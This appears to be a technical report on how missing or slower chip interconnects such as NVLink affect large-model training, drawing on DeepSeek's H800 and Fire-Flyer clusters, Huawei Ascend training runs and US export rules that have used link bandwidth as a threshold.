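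Even with NVLink, more tensor parallelism can slow training. Patel and Nishball found that GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, trained faster on H100s with each layer split over four GPUs than over all eight in the server. Splitting a layer eight ways leaves each GPU with matrices too small to process efficiently.

### Computing and communicating at the same time

The calculation so far assumes that chips stop computing while they communicate. If they could overlap the two perfectly, a step would take only as long as the slower one, and communication would add no time unless the ratio exceeded 100 per cent. The ratio is below that for all four connections in the worked example.

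Real training falls between these extremes. Gradient traffic is fairly easy to overlap with computation, because chips can send one layer's gradients while they calculate the next layer's. Tensor parallelism is harder to overlap, because the chips need the sum they are exchanging before they can start the next calculation. Software can get around this by dividing the tokens into two sets and computing on one while the chips exchange results for the other, but smaller sets use the chip less efficiently. Communication also occupies some of the GPU's processing units. Patel and Nishball list communication routines that use fewer of these units among the software changes that raised H100 utilisation on GPT-3 from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024.

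Overlapping communication with computation therefore matters about as much as link speed. Depending on the software, an H100 on PCIe could lose more than a third of its speed to tensor parallelism or, in principle, almost none.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, adding parameters increases the computing per token, so computing grows along with communication. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its computing can grow more slowly than its size. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in its main model but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The chips have to store all of the experts but do relatively little arithmetic between exchanges of data, so less of the communication can happen while they compute.

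A rough calculation for DeepSeek-V3 shows how link speed affects training time. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and it sends each token to eight routed experts. A token's values travel to the experts and back, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. At two bytes per value, that is 4 × 8 × 7,168 × 2, or about 459 kilobytes per token in each layer, assuming that every chosen expert is on another chip. Each token also needs about 3.6 billion operations per layer, which take 9 microseconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sending the data takes about 1 microsecond over H100 NVLink and 9 microseconds over a 400 Gb/s network. Communication therefore adds about 11 per cent to the computing time over NVLink and about 100 per cent over the network.

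This agrees fairly well with NVIDIA's experience. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that all-to-all traffic can take up to 60 per cent of training time for models like DeepSeek-V3 if the experts span several servers and the communication is unoptimised.

The size of the scale-up domain also matters more for these models. Eight chips are enough for tensor parallelism in many dense models, but developers often want to spread experts over 32 or 64 chips. With eight-chip servers, they must either send expert traffic over the network between servers or keep the experts within each server and divide the model in other ways.

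Faster links bring large gains if the experts fit within the domain. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) modelled a mixture-of-experts system with 1.8 trillion parameters and domains of 128 chips. Doubling link speed from 450 GB/s improved performance 1.6-fold, and raising it eightfold improved it 2.6-fold. In the dense example above, doubling NVLink's speed would gain at most 4 per cent.

### How large a run can get before the links hold it back

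Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could be before data movement left chips idle. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a simulator. For each size of run, it tries the possible combinations of the four kinds of parallelism and picks the fastest. They set the limit where utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain.

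The simulator represents a model as a stack of matrix multiplications and ignores smaller operations. It assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a batch size that grows slowly as runs get larger, and chips that never fail. It also assumes that most communication other than data parallelism's overlaps with computation. Most of these simplifications make the results optimistic. The main case uses servers with eight H100 GPUs each, connected by NVLink inside the servers and InfiniBand between them.

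| H100 system | Limit for dense models (operations) | Limit for mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers on InfiniBand | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed everywhere and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The first limit for dense models is about 500 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Extending NVLink speeds to the whole cluster, which amounts to a scale-up domain of unlimited size, raises that limit 20-fold.

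Latency, the delay before even the shortest message arrives, matters little in current runs. An InfiniBand message takes about a microsecond and an all-reduce over NVLink in an eight-GPU server takes about ten microseconds, while a typical matrix multiplication in training takes between one and ten milliseconds. Latency becomes a problem in much larger runs because layers and training steps must run in order, and adding chips shortens the computing time for each layer but not the delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that latency would limit any three-month run to about 2 × 10³¹ operations, however many GPUs it used. This is the only absolute limit in their analysis, and it applies to chips with NVLink too.

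They didn't simulate GPUs without scale-up links, but their simplified formula for bandwidth limits can be used to estimate the limit for such GPUs. The formula treats each server as one large chip. An H100 with no NVLink and its own 400 Gb/s network connection has one-eighth of the arithmetic speed, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth of an eight-GPU server. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth is the same, but the limit is proportional to the square of the unit's arithmetic speed, so it is 64 times lower for the single H100. The estimate is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a dense model, nearly eight times the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

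By this estimate, H100s without NVLink could have trained any 2024 model at good utilisation, given suitable software, but would probably struggle to do the same for today's frontier models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the largest training run of late 2024 used roughly 10²⁶ operations, and that this figure grows 4.2-fold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs now use about 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

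Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect that once bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Doubling the cluster would then reduce each GPU's output by 16 to 21 per cent, but the whole cluster would still train about 60 to 70 per cent faster.

These limits are all very uncertain. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch sizes could grow faster, in line with a study by DeepSeek, the main limit for dense models rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³. The table's ranking of the systems is more reliable than its numbers.

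### What 72-chip domains gain over eight-chip servers

Nvidia sells the same generation of Blackwell chips in 72-GPU racks (the GB200 and GB300) and in eight-GPU servers (the B200 and B300). Comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of domain size. Nvidia's *Performance*, the benchmark page for its training software, gives results for both. The figures below, from software release 26.02.01, show tokens per second per GPU, with the rack first. All three models are mixtures of experts.

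| Model | GPUs used | GB300 rack v B300 server | GB200 rack v B200 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 8 | 30,411 v 29,454 (+3%) | 26,373 v 26,695 (−1%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 19,366 v 15,031 (+29%) | 15,754 v 13,722 (+15%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 4,691 v 3,099 (+51%) | 4,021 v 2,790 (+44%) |

The first row compares the chips themselves, because the job uses only eight GPUs and fits in one domain on either product. The speeds are nearly equal. The racks are faster when the job needs more GPUs than one server has. The DeepSeek-V3 runs on racks spread the experts over 32 or 64 GPUs and used two or four pipeline groups, while the runs on servers kept the experts within eight GPUs and needed 16 pipeline groups.

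Poor settings can slow training more than a small domain does. In the previous release, NVIDIA ran GPT-OSS on B300 servers with the experts spread over all 64 GPUs, so their traffic crossed the network, and each GPU processed 8,359 tokens per second. Keeping the experts within each server raised this to 15,031, while the GB300's speed barely changed between releases. The GB300 racks' advantage therefore fell from 2.3-fold to 1.3-fold with no change in hardware.

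In release 26.02.01, the GB300 was 2.5 times as fast as the B300 on Qwen3-235B, but this larger gap probably has a similar cause. The older B200 had beaten the B300 by about 40 per cent on the same model in the previous release, which suggests the B300 was poorly configured. The GB200 beat the B200 by 43 per cent in that release, in line with the DeepSeek-V3 results. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the racks and may have put less work into tuning the servers.

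The evidence of a gain from a larger domain is weaker for dense models. In an earlier release, on Llama 3.1-405B with 128 GPUs, the GB200 processed 729 tokens per second and the B200 664 in one 8-bit format, but in another the GB200 processed 578 and the B200 622. The settings differed, so neither result isolates the effect of the domain. NVIDIA has also advertised the GB200 rack as 2.2 times as fast as the previous generation on this model, but the rack has both a larger domain and a faster chip.

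For dense models, domain size may matter more in larger clusters. Arfeen and colleagues studied a dense model with 480 billion parameters and found that domain size made little difference at 8,000 GPUs. At 32,000 GPUs, domains of 32 chips reached 87 per cent of their reference speed and domains of eight reached 68 per cent, so each GPU did about 28 per cent more work in the larger domains. These figures probably come from the simulator used elsewhere in the paper, since a real test would have needed 32,000 GPUs in each configuration.

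Large domains also have a drawback, because one failed chip can disrupt the others that share its layers. Arfeen and colleagues calculated that when a job splits each layer over 64 GPUs, only 94 per cent of the cluster may be available if 0.1 per cent of the GPUs fail. They propose letting a damaged group continue with fewer chips, which would avoid most of the loss.

The largest runs on 72-GPU racks send much of their traffic over an ordinary network. When NVIDIA increased the number of GPUs training DeepSeek-V3 from 256 to 1,024, each GPU kept 98.5 per cent of its speed, although the racks exchanged gradients over 800 Gb/s connections with a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported a benchmark run of the same model on 8,192 GPUs, or more than a hundred racks.

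Recent software improvements have raised throughput about as much as larger domains have. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Performance*, for release 26.08, lists 6,288 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, 34 per cent more than in release 26.02.01.

Missing or short-range links therefore reduce a chip's useful speed by an amount analysts can estimate. In the dense example, replacing NVLink with PCIe slows an H100 by at most about a third. For DeepSeek-V3, using eight-GPU servers instead of 72-GPU racks also reduces speed by about a third, and even when expert traffic takes 60 per cent of training time, 40 per cent remains for everything else. A developer can compensate with more chips or a longer run, at a cost that rises as models grow.

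## What have developers trained on chips with slow or missing links?

DeepSeek's engineers have written more openly than most about training on chips with slow or missing links. In 2021 they built a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs without NVLink, and in 2024 they trained a leading model on GPUs with NVLink that Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export rules. Other Chinese companies have since trained large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which do arithmetic more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but can have fast links.

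### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in eight-GPU servers. The H800 is an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s one way. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that about 160 GB/s of that 200 is reached in practice. The network between servers was not cut. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, the same ratio as in Nvidia's own H100 servers.

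DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Zhao and colleagues put the compute at 250 billion operations per token, so pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1-405B. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Those hours would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 each. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model beat Llama 3.1-405B's base model on most benchmarks.

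The engineers first gave up tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on NVLink. V3 is less than half as wide as Llama 3.1-405B, so splitting its layers would have slowed training substantially. By the formula in the previous section, an eight-way split would have added about 43 per cent to the computing time on H800s and 19 per cent on H100s, if no communication overlapped with computing.

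Without tensor parallelism, the developers needed other ways to fit the model into memory. They divided the layers among 16 pipeline groups and spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. They also stored the optimiser's running averages in 16-bit numbers and some activations in 8-bit numbers, and recalculated other activations when needed.

The experts were now in different servers, so much of their traffic had to cross InfiniBand. A token's eight routed experts could have been in eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited the router to experts in at most four servers per token. A GPU sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, so at most four copies cross the network instead of as many as eight. The GPU that receives a copy forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

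NVLink was still about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand in practice, so DeepSeek could send each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without delaying traffic between servers. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead.

The last step was to overlap the remaining communication with computing. DeepSeek put the ratio of computing to communication at roughly 1:1, so a GPU that did one and then the other would spend about half its time waiting. Its engineers wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which pairs one piece of the batch on its forward pass with another on its backward pass. While a GPU computes on one piece, it exchanges tokens for the other. DualPipe also feeds pieces into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces idle time but doubles the memory needed for parameters.

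### What the slower NVLink cost

DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 GPU, or 15 per cent, for communication, which left those units' matrix circuits almost idle. Zhao and colleagues also complain that the gap in speed between NVLink and InfiniBand made the communication software harder to write. They measured a further 2 seconds of pipeline idle time in each 20-second training step.

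The H800 causes only part of this. A developer with H100s in eight-GPU servers would also have to send expert traffic over InfiniBand and would have some pipeline idle time. Zhao and colleagues don't compare the two chips, so their figures don't isolate the effect of the slower NVLink.

DeepSeek reports that each GPU performed 385 trillion useful operations per second while training V3. That is 39 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, close to the 41 per cent that Meta achieved on H100s. But the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its engineers did most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers and reached only about 19 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak.

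DeepSeek's H800 cluster processed 273 billion tokens per day, or about 1,540 per second on each GPU. In the NVIDIA benchmark described earlier, each GPU in a B300 server processed 3,099 tokens per second on the same model, about twice as many. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with B300s, gives that chip a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 2.3 times the H800's. The B300's NVLink is 4.5 times as fast as the H800's. DeepSeek's H800s therefore processed slightly more tokens relative to their peak arithmetic speed than the B300s did. The settings differed and NVIDIA has since improved its software, but the H800's slower NVLink clearly didn't cause a large loss in training speed.

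V3 is weaker evidence about chips with no scale-up link, because DeepSeek's routing method relied on NVLink to forward tokens inside each server. Without that forwarding, the sender could transmit a separate copy to each expert, which would double the InfiniBand traffic for a token whose experts are in four servers. If DeepSeek's 1:1 ratio of computing to communication already included the limit of four servers per token, communication would take twice as long as computing, and training would run at about half speed. If the ratio described traffic before the limit, most of the communication could still happen during computing.

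When generating text for users, DeepSeek bypasses NVLink for some expert traffic and sends tokens directly between GPUs over InfiniBand to reduce delay. Generating text involves far less data than training, but the software for direct transfers already exists.

### Fire-Flyer, a cluster built without NVLink

The older cluster is closer to the hardware that the exclusion would cover. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes about 1,250 servers, each with eight PCIe A100s and a single 200 Gb/s InfiniBand card. The eight GPUs shared 25 GB/s of network bandwidth, or about 3 GB/s each. Each H800 in the V3 cluster had 16 times as much.

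This was a sensible design for 2021. Many popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters and fitted on one GPU, so the GPUs mainly had to exchange gradients. An and colleagues compare the cluster with one made of Nvidia's standard server, the DGX-A100:

| | Fire-Flyer | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | None at first | 300 GB/s one way among eight GPUs |
| 200 Gb/s InfiniBand cards per server | 1 | 9 |
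| 16-bit matrix multiplication per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative price of network | 350 | 4,000 |

The Fire-Flyer cluster cost about half as much in total, and roughly a third of the saving came from the network. An and colleagues say it delivers 80 per cent of the performance for half the cost, but the comparison they print is for matrix multiplication, which needs no communication between GPUs. It reflects the PCIe card's lower arithmetic speed but not the effect of missing links. They do not report a comparison of the two systems training a large model.

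The missing links caused trouble at first. Nvidia's standard communication library summed gradients across servers at only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s, partly because the servers' processors handled direct transfers between GPUs and network cards badly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own library, HFReduce, which raised the speed to between 6.3 and 8.1 GB/s. Each GPU copies its gradients to the server's main memory, the server's processor adds up the eight sets, and only the total crosses the network. This also leaves the GPUs free to continue computing. HFReduce halved the training time of VGG16, an image-recognition model, compared with the standard software.

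HFReduce suited models that fitted on one GPU. Large language models didn't fit, so An and colleagues wanted to use tensor parallelism, but PCIe was too slow for it. They had designed the servers with room for NVLink bridges but had left them out at first because of the cost and the risk of faults. They now added bridges that joined the cards in pairs at 300 GB/s one way, which also raised the speed of gradient sums to more than 10 GB/s. NVLink errors later made up 43 per cent of the GPU errors they logged in a year.

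The purchase is evidence for excluding chips without fast links, since engineers who had designed a whole cluster around PCIe still paid for links once they turned to language models. But those links connected only pairs of cards, whereas Nvidia's standard servers link eight GPUs. A test requiring domains of at least eight GPUs would have excluded the cluster both before and after the upgrade. The cluster's 10,000 A100s amount to about 3,150 H100e, more than Pilz and colleagues required for their list of leading systems in March 2025.

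### How well the PCIe cluster trained language models

An and colleagues timed two language models on the cluster. The first was LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model with 13 billion parameters. A training step took 9.7 seconds on 512 GPUs. If their batch size of 4,096 refers to sequences of 2,048 tokens, each GPU performed about 130 trillion useful operations per second, or 42 per cent of the A100's peak. Meta reached almost the same percentage of its chips' peak when training Llama 3.1-405B with full NVLink, although that model was 31 times as large and ran on many more GPUs.

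Going from 64 to 512 GPUs made each training step 6.6 times as fast, which is 82 per cent of the ideal eightfold gain. An and colleagues report 91 per cent, which doesn't match their step times.

The second model was DeepSeekMoE-16B, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Compared with a run on 40 GPUs, efficiency was 93 per cent on 320 GPUs and 76 per cent on 640. Some loss is normal, because a fixed batch gives each GPU less work as the cluster grows. But the drop is a reason not to assume that 10,000 GPUs would have trained one model as efficiently.

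It is also unclear how much these tests relied on NVLink. An and colleagues list pipeline parallelism in the settings for both models and don't mention tensor parallelism, but they don't say whether the NVLink bridges were in use. If the bridges were not in use, the tests show language models training efficiently over PCIe and a very low-bandwidth network. Otherwise, the results apply to pairs of chips linked by NVLink.

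DeepSeek's plans for its next cluster suggest that its engineers felt most limited by the network between servers. An and colleagues proposed another PCIe design, this time for large mixture-of-experts models, with one network card per GPU instead of one for every eight. They were also considering a multi-plane network, in which each of a server's eight network cards connects to a separate set of switches. The V3 cluster had both features, as well as NVLink among all eight GPUs in each server. DeepSeek therefore improved the connections both within and between servers before it trained V3, a model 40 times as large as DeepSeekMoE-16B.

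### Large runs on Huawei's Ascend chips

By 2026, the largest training runs on Chinese chips had overtaken V3 in scale. As recently as 17 June, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported no known case of a top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips. Less than two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, described it as China's largest model trained on domestic chips.

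Meituan pre-trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators in just over a month. The company didn't name the chip, but *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (数智前线, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, identifies it as Huawei's Ascend and reports that the training text exceeded 35 trillion tokens. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the model uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average and that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens per day.

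At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times as many as V3 and about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1-405B. Each accelerator performed roughly 67 trillion useful operations per second. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Ascend systems, uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second per chip. If Meituan's chips have a similar peak, utilisation was about 19 per cent, or about half that if Meituan counts a package of two such chips as one accelerator.

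Low utilisation can have causes other than slow links. Beam's developers reached only 21 per cent utilisation on B300s, which have NVLink. Accounts of Meituan's work mention communication faults among many other problems, including hardware failures, small and slow memory, and basic software routines that the engineers had to write themselves. Nvidia's customers can usually get these routines ready-made. 数智前线 also reports that when iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, began training on Ascends in 2023, Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and more than a thousand engineers worked on it at its peak.

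*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by China Telecom's AI lab, describes pre-training a model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Fast links join the chips inside each of Huawei's large "SuperPoD" systems, and separate links join the SuperPoDs. The engineers split the training state across chips inside a SuperPoD, where each chip can quickly fetch the parameters it needs. Only summing gradients across replicas uses the links between SuperPoDs.

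China Telecom used its fast links to avoid pipeline parallelism, which DeepSeek relied on to make up for slow links. In a test on 1,024 chips with very long texts, China Telecom's method was about 14.5 per cent faster than a standard pipeline. An earlier China Telecom paper, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), describes models of up to a trillion parameters trained on Ascend clusters, so LongCat-2.0 was probably not the first model of that size trained on Chinese chips, although some press reports said it was.

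Other developers have moved more cautiously. A Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) and *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training refines a finished model and takes much less computing than pre-training, which DeepSeek had reportedly done on Nvidia chips for its V4 models. Feng wrote in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. By November, DeepSeek was planning to use Ascends for its next generation of models, according to *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026).

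If the Ascends were in systems with fast links, none of these runs used chips that the exclusion is meant to leave out. The runs are better evidence against setting a minimum arithmetic speed than against the exclusion. Meituan trained a model with more compute than V3 on chips with modest speed and immature software, because it could connect 50,000 of them.

The H20's links are unusually fast for its arithmetic speed, so even if Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on a large H20 cluster, as IFP inferred, the run would be little evidence about training on chips without fast links.

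### Cards with no scale-up link

Published training runs on cards without an NVLink connector are much smaller. *LLMQ* (2025) presents software for training on the RTX 4090, the L40S and similar hardware. In one test, a single RTX 4090 fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems in about half an hour. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model, so this is useful to a small laboratory but is not a step towards frontier pre-training.

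*LLMQ* reports that a single L40S reached only about 270 trillion operations per second on one large matrix multiplication, three-quarters of its advertised 362 trillion. H100e may therefore overstate what an L40S can do even when it doesn't have to communicate with other cards.

That leaves Fire-Flyer as the largest documented case, with tests of models with 13 and 16 billion parameters on up to 640 GPUs. It belongs in this class only if the bridges were idle. An and colleagues published step times for these tests but not the compute of complete runs. At the speed they measured, training LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens would take 512 GPUs about 13 days and use 7.8 × 10²² operations.

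The table compares this with the completed runs and with the earlier estimate of about 2 × 10²⁷ operations for today's largest.

| Run | Scale-up link | Operations | Today's largest runs are bigger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B on Fire-Flyer (hypothetical full run) | None, or pairs of cards | 7.8 × 10²² | 26,000 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | NVLink at 200 GB/s one way | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 times |
| LongCat-2.0 | Probably Huawei's own | 1 × 10²⁵ | 200 times |
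| Llama 3.1-405B | NVLink at 450 GB/s one way | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 53 times |

The gap in the first row supports excluding chips without fast links if the question is what developers have done. It is weaker evidence of what the hardware can do, because developers who could afford tens of thousands of accelerators had reasons to buy linked ones. Fire-Flyer's original purpose was to train small models cheaply, and its network had far less bandwidth than the one DeepSeek later built for V3. None of these cases includes a failed attempt to train a very large model on unlinked cards with a fast network.

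A developer trying this today would have better hardware. The RTX PRO 6000 has about half the H800's arithmetic speed, somewhat more memory and a PCIe connection fast enough for a 400 Gb/s network card. If the cards ran at the same share of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s did, about 4,000 of them could repeat V3's pre-training in the same 54 days. If the lack of NVLink halved their speed, the job would take about 8,000 cards. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like V3's costs about $4,400 per GPU, so connecting the cards would cost roughly another $18 million to $35 million.

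## How have export rules and cluster definitions used link speed?

From October 2022 to October 2023, US export rules worked much like the exclusion, because a seller needed a licence to send an AI chip to China only if the chip had both fast arithmetic and fast links. The government then dropped the link condition. In 2025 it brought link speed back as one of several features that could each make a chip subject to a licence. Rules that define a computing cluster have instead used the speed of the network between machines.

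### The 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these export rules. With *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it tried to slow China's progress in weapons design, military AI and surveillance by restricting chips and supercomputers. The rule controlled any chip that met two conditions:

- The chip's inputs and outputs could carry at least 600 GB/s in total, with both directions added together and connections to memory left out.
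- The chip had a processing score of at least 4,800. BIS later refined this score and named it total processing performance (TPP).

BIS planned to refuse most applications to send such chips to China.

The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and connections that carry 664 GB/s (600 from NVLink and 64 from PCIe Gen4). Exporters had to use the highest speeds in the maker's manual or brochure, so anyone with the datasheet could classify a chip. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia could not avoid the rule by adding a software limit that buyers could remove.

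The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. Including PCIe, the A800's connections carry 464 GB/s and the H800's carry 528 GB/s. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged that such chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and estimated that hundreds of thousands had been shipped to China. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s, which supported their judgement about performance.

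Cards without NVLink needed no redesign. The L40S, for example, has a TPP of 5,864, well above the TPP threshold, but its PCIe Gen4 connection carries only 64 GB/s.

The rule also had a lower tier, which a chip could fall into on link speed alone. According to Berkeley Lab, it covered chips whose connections carried at least 150 GB/s or that reached a modest processing speed. This tier mattered for only a few destinations, such as North Korea. Its link threshold was so low that a card with only PCIe Gen6, at about 256 GB/s, would exceed it.

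### Why BIS dropped the link condition

BIS announced in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. It cited public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis of the first rule. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS added that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China so that they did not meet the link condition. In one reply in the preamble, BIS says it "retains this parameter", but the revised control contains no link condition.

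Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. For chips somewhat below these thresholds, sellers had to notify BIS before exporting to China, and BIS had 25 days to object.

BIS added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise match a restricted chip by combining a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. According to CSET, simply lowering the TPP threshold would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates newer designs from older ones because newer chips do more arithmetic per square millimetre and usually use less energy.

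BIS thus assumed that buyers can join small chips into a powerful system. But the rule adds up only the chips on one circuit board, so it counts eight small chips on a shared board together and eight separate cards in the same server individually.

The table applies both rules to exports to China. The link figures add NVLink and PCIe, in both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
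|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | Free | Licence |
| H100 SXM | 15,800 | 1,028 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 528 | Free | Licence |
| L40S | 5,864 | 64 | Free | Licence |
| L4 | 1,940 | 64 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,300 | 64 | Free | Notice |
| H20 | 2,370 | 1,028 | Free | Free |

Removing the link condition was enough to bring the L40S under the export rules, because its TPP exceeds 4,800. The density condition matters for smaller cards such as the L4. The L4's TPP is only about 1,940, but its die is only 294 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.6.

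BIS's finding about training applies to the A800 and H800, which kept 400 GB/s of NVLink. BIS presented no comparable evidence about cards without NVLink. Patel and colleagues described the L40S as a way to take advantage of "dumb buyers" who saw its advertised arithmetic speed and expected it to perform like an A100, and they thought the L4 was far too weak to restrict. The 2023 rule is therefore good evidence that a moderate cut in link speed makes little difference to training, but it doesn't establish how useful a chip with no scale-up link is.

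### Chips not made for data centres

BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that makers neither design nor market for data centres, because it wanted to avoid controlling more and more of these chips as they became faster. Chips of this kind above 4,800, such as the RTX 4090, need only advance notice for export to China. BIS also invited comments on how to cover only the chips that would raise concerns about large-scale AI training.

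Links still play a small part in this exemption, even though the 2023 rule sets no minimum link speed. CSET lists a high-bandwidth connection socket as one feature that would suggest a maker designed a chip for data centres.

An exempt chip can have up to 30 per cent of an H100's TPP. Ten thousand chips at that limit would amount to about 3,000 H100e, nearly as much as DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster. BIS can reasonably accept this, because a licence requirement would burden a large trade in gaming hardware to stop a few buyers. That reason doesn't apply to an analyst adding up the world's compute, because counting a gaming card places no burden on its owner.

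### The H20 and the return of link speed

Nvidia designed the H20 around the rules soon after Patel and colleagues predicted, in October 2023, that it could not design another such chip. The H20's TPP of about 2,370 is just under the 2,400 at which the main notice requirement starts. Its die is the same 814-square-millimetre one as the H100's, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other notice requirement starts. BIS counts the whole area of a logic die, so disabling arithmetic units lowers a chip's density as well as its TPP. Nvidia could leave the H20's NVLink at full speed because the rule no longer limited link speed.

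The government then restricted the features that Nvidia had kept. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing to investors that on 9 April 2025 the government told it to obtain a licence before sending China an H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

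The filing gives no numbers, but bills in Congress do. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would give Congress a process for overseeing exports of AI chips to China and other adversaries, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, lists its thresholds. A chip would be covered if it met any one of several TPP and density tests, or any one of these:

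- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
- interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s
- at least 1,700 GB/s for the two together

U.S. Senate bill S.4456 has the same memory and interconnect thresholds. The GAIN AI Act, an earlier proposal to give American buyers priority, also included both kinds of bandwidth in its definition of an advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

The H20 has about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so it exceeds the memory threshold and the combined one. The H20, H100 and H200 all fall below the interconnect threshold, because NVLink and PCIe together provide only 1,028 GB/s on each chip. Among Nvidia's main data-centre chips, the interconnect threshold alone would cover only Blackwell and later generations, which have at least 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

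Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, was a version of the RTX PRO 6000 with slower memory. In August 2025, Reuters reported its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s threshold in the bills. Adding 128 GB/s for PCIe Gen5 brings the total to 1,526 GB/s, which is also below the combined threshold of 1,700 GB/s. A scale-up link faster than about 170 GB/s, less than a fifth of the speed of the H100's NVLink, would have put the card over that combined threshold.

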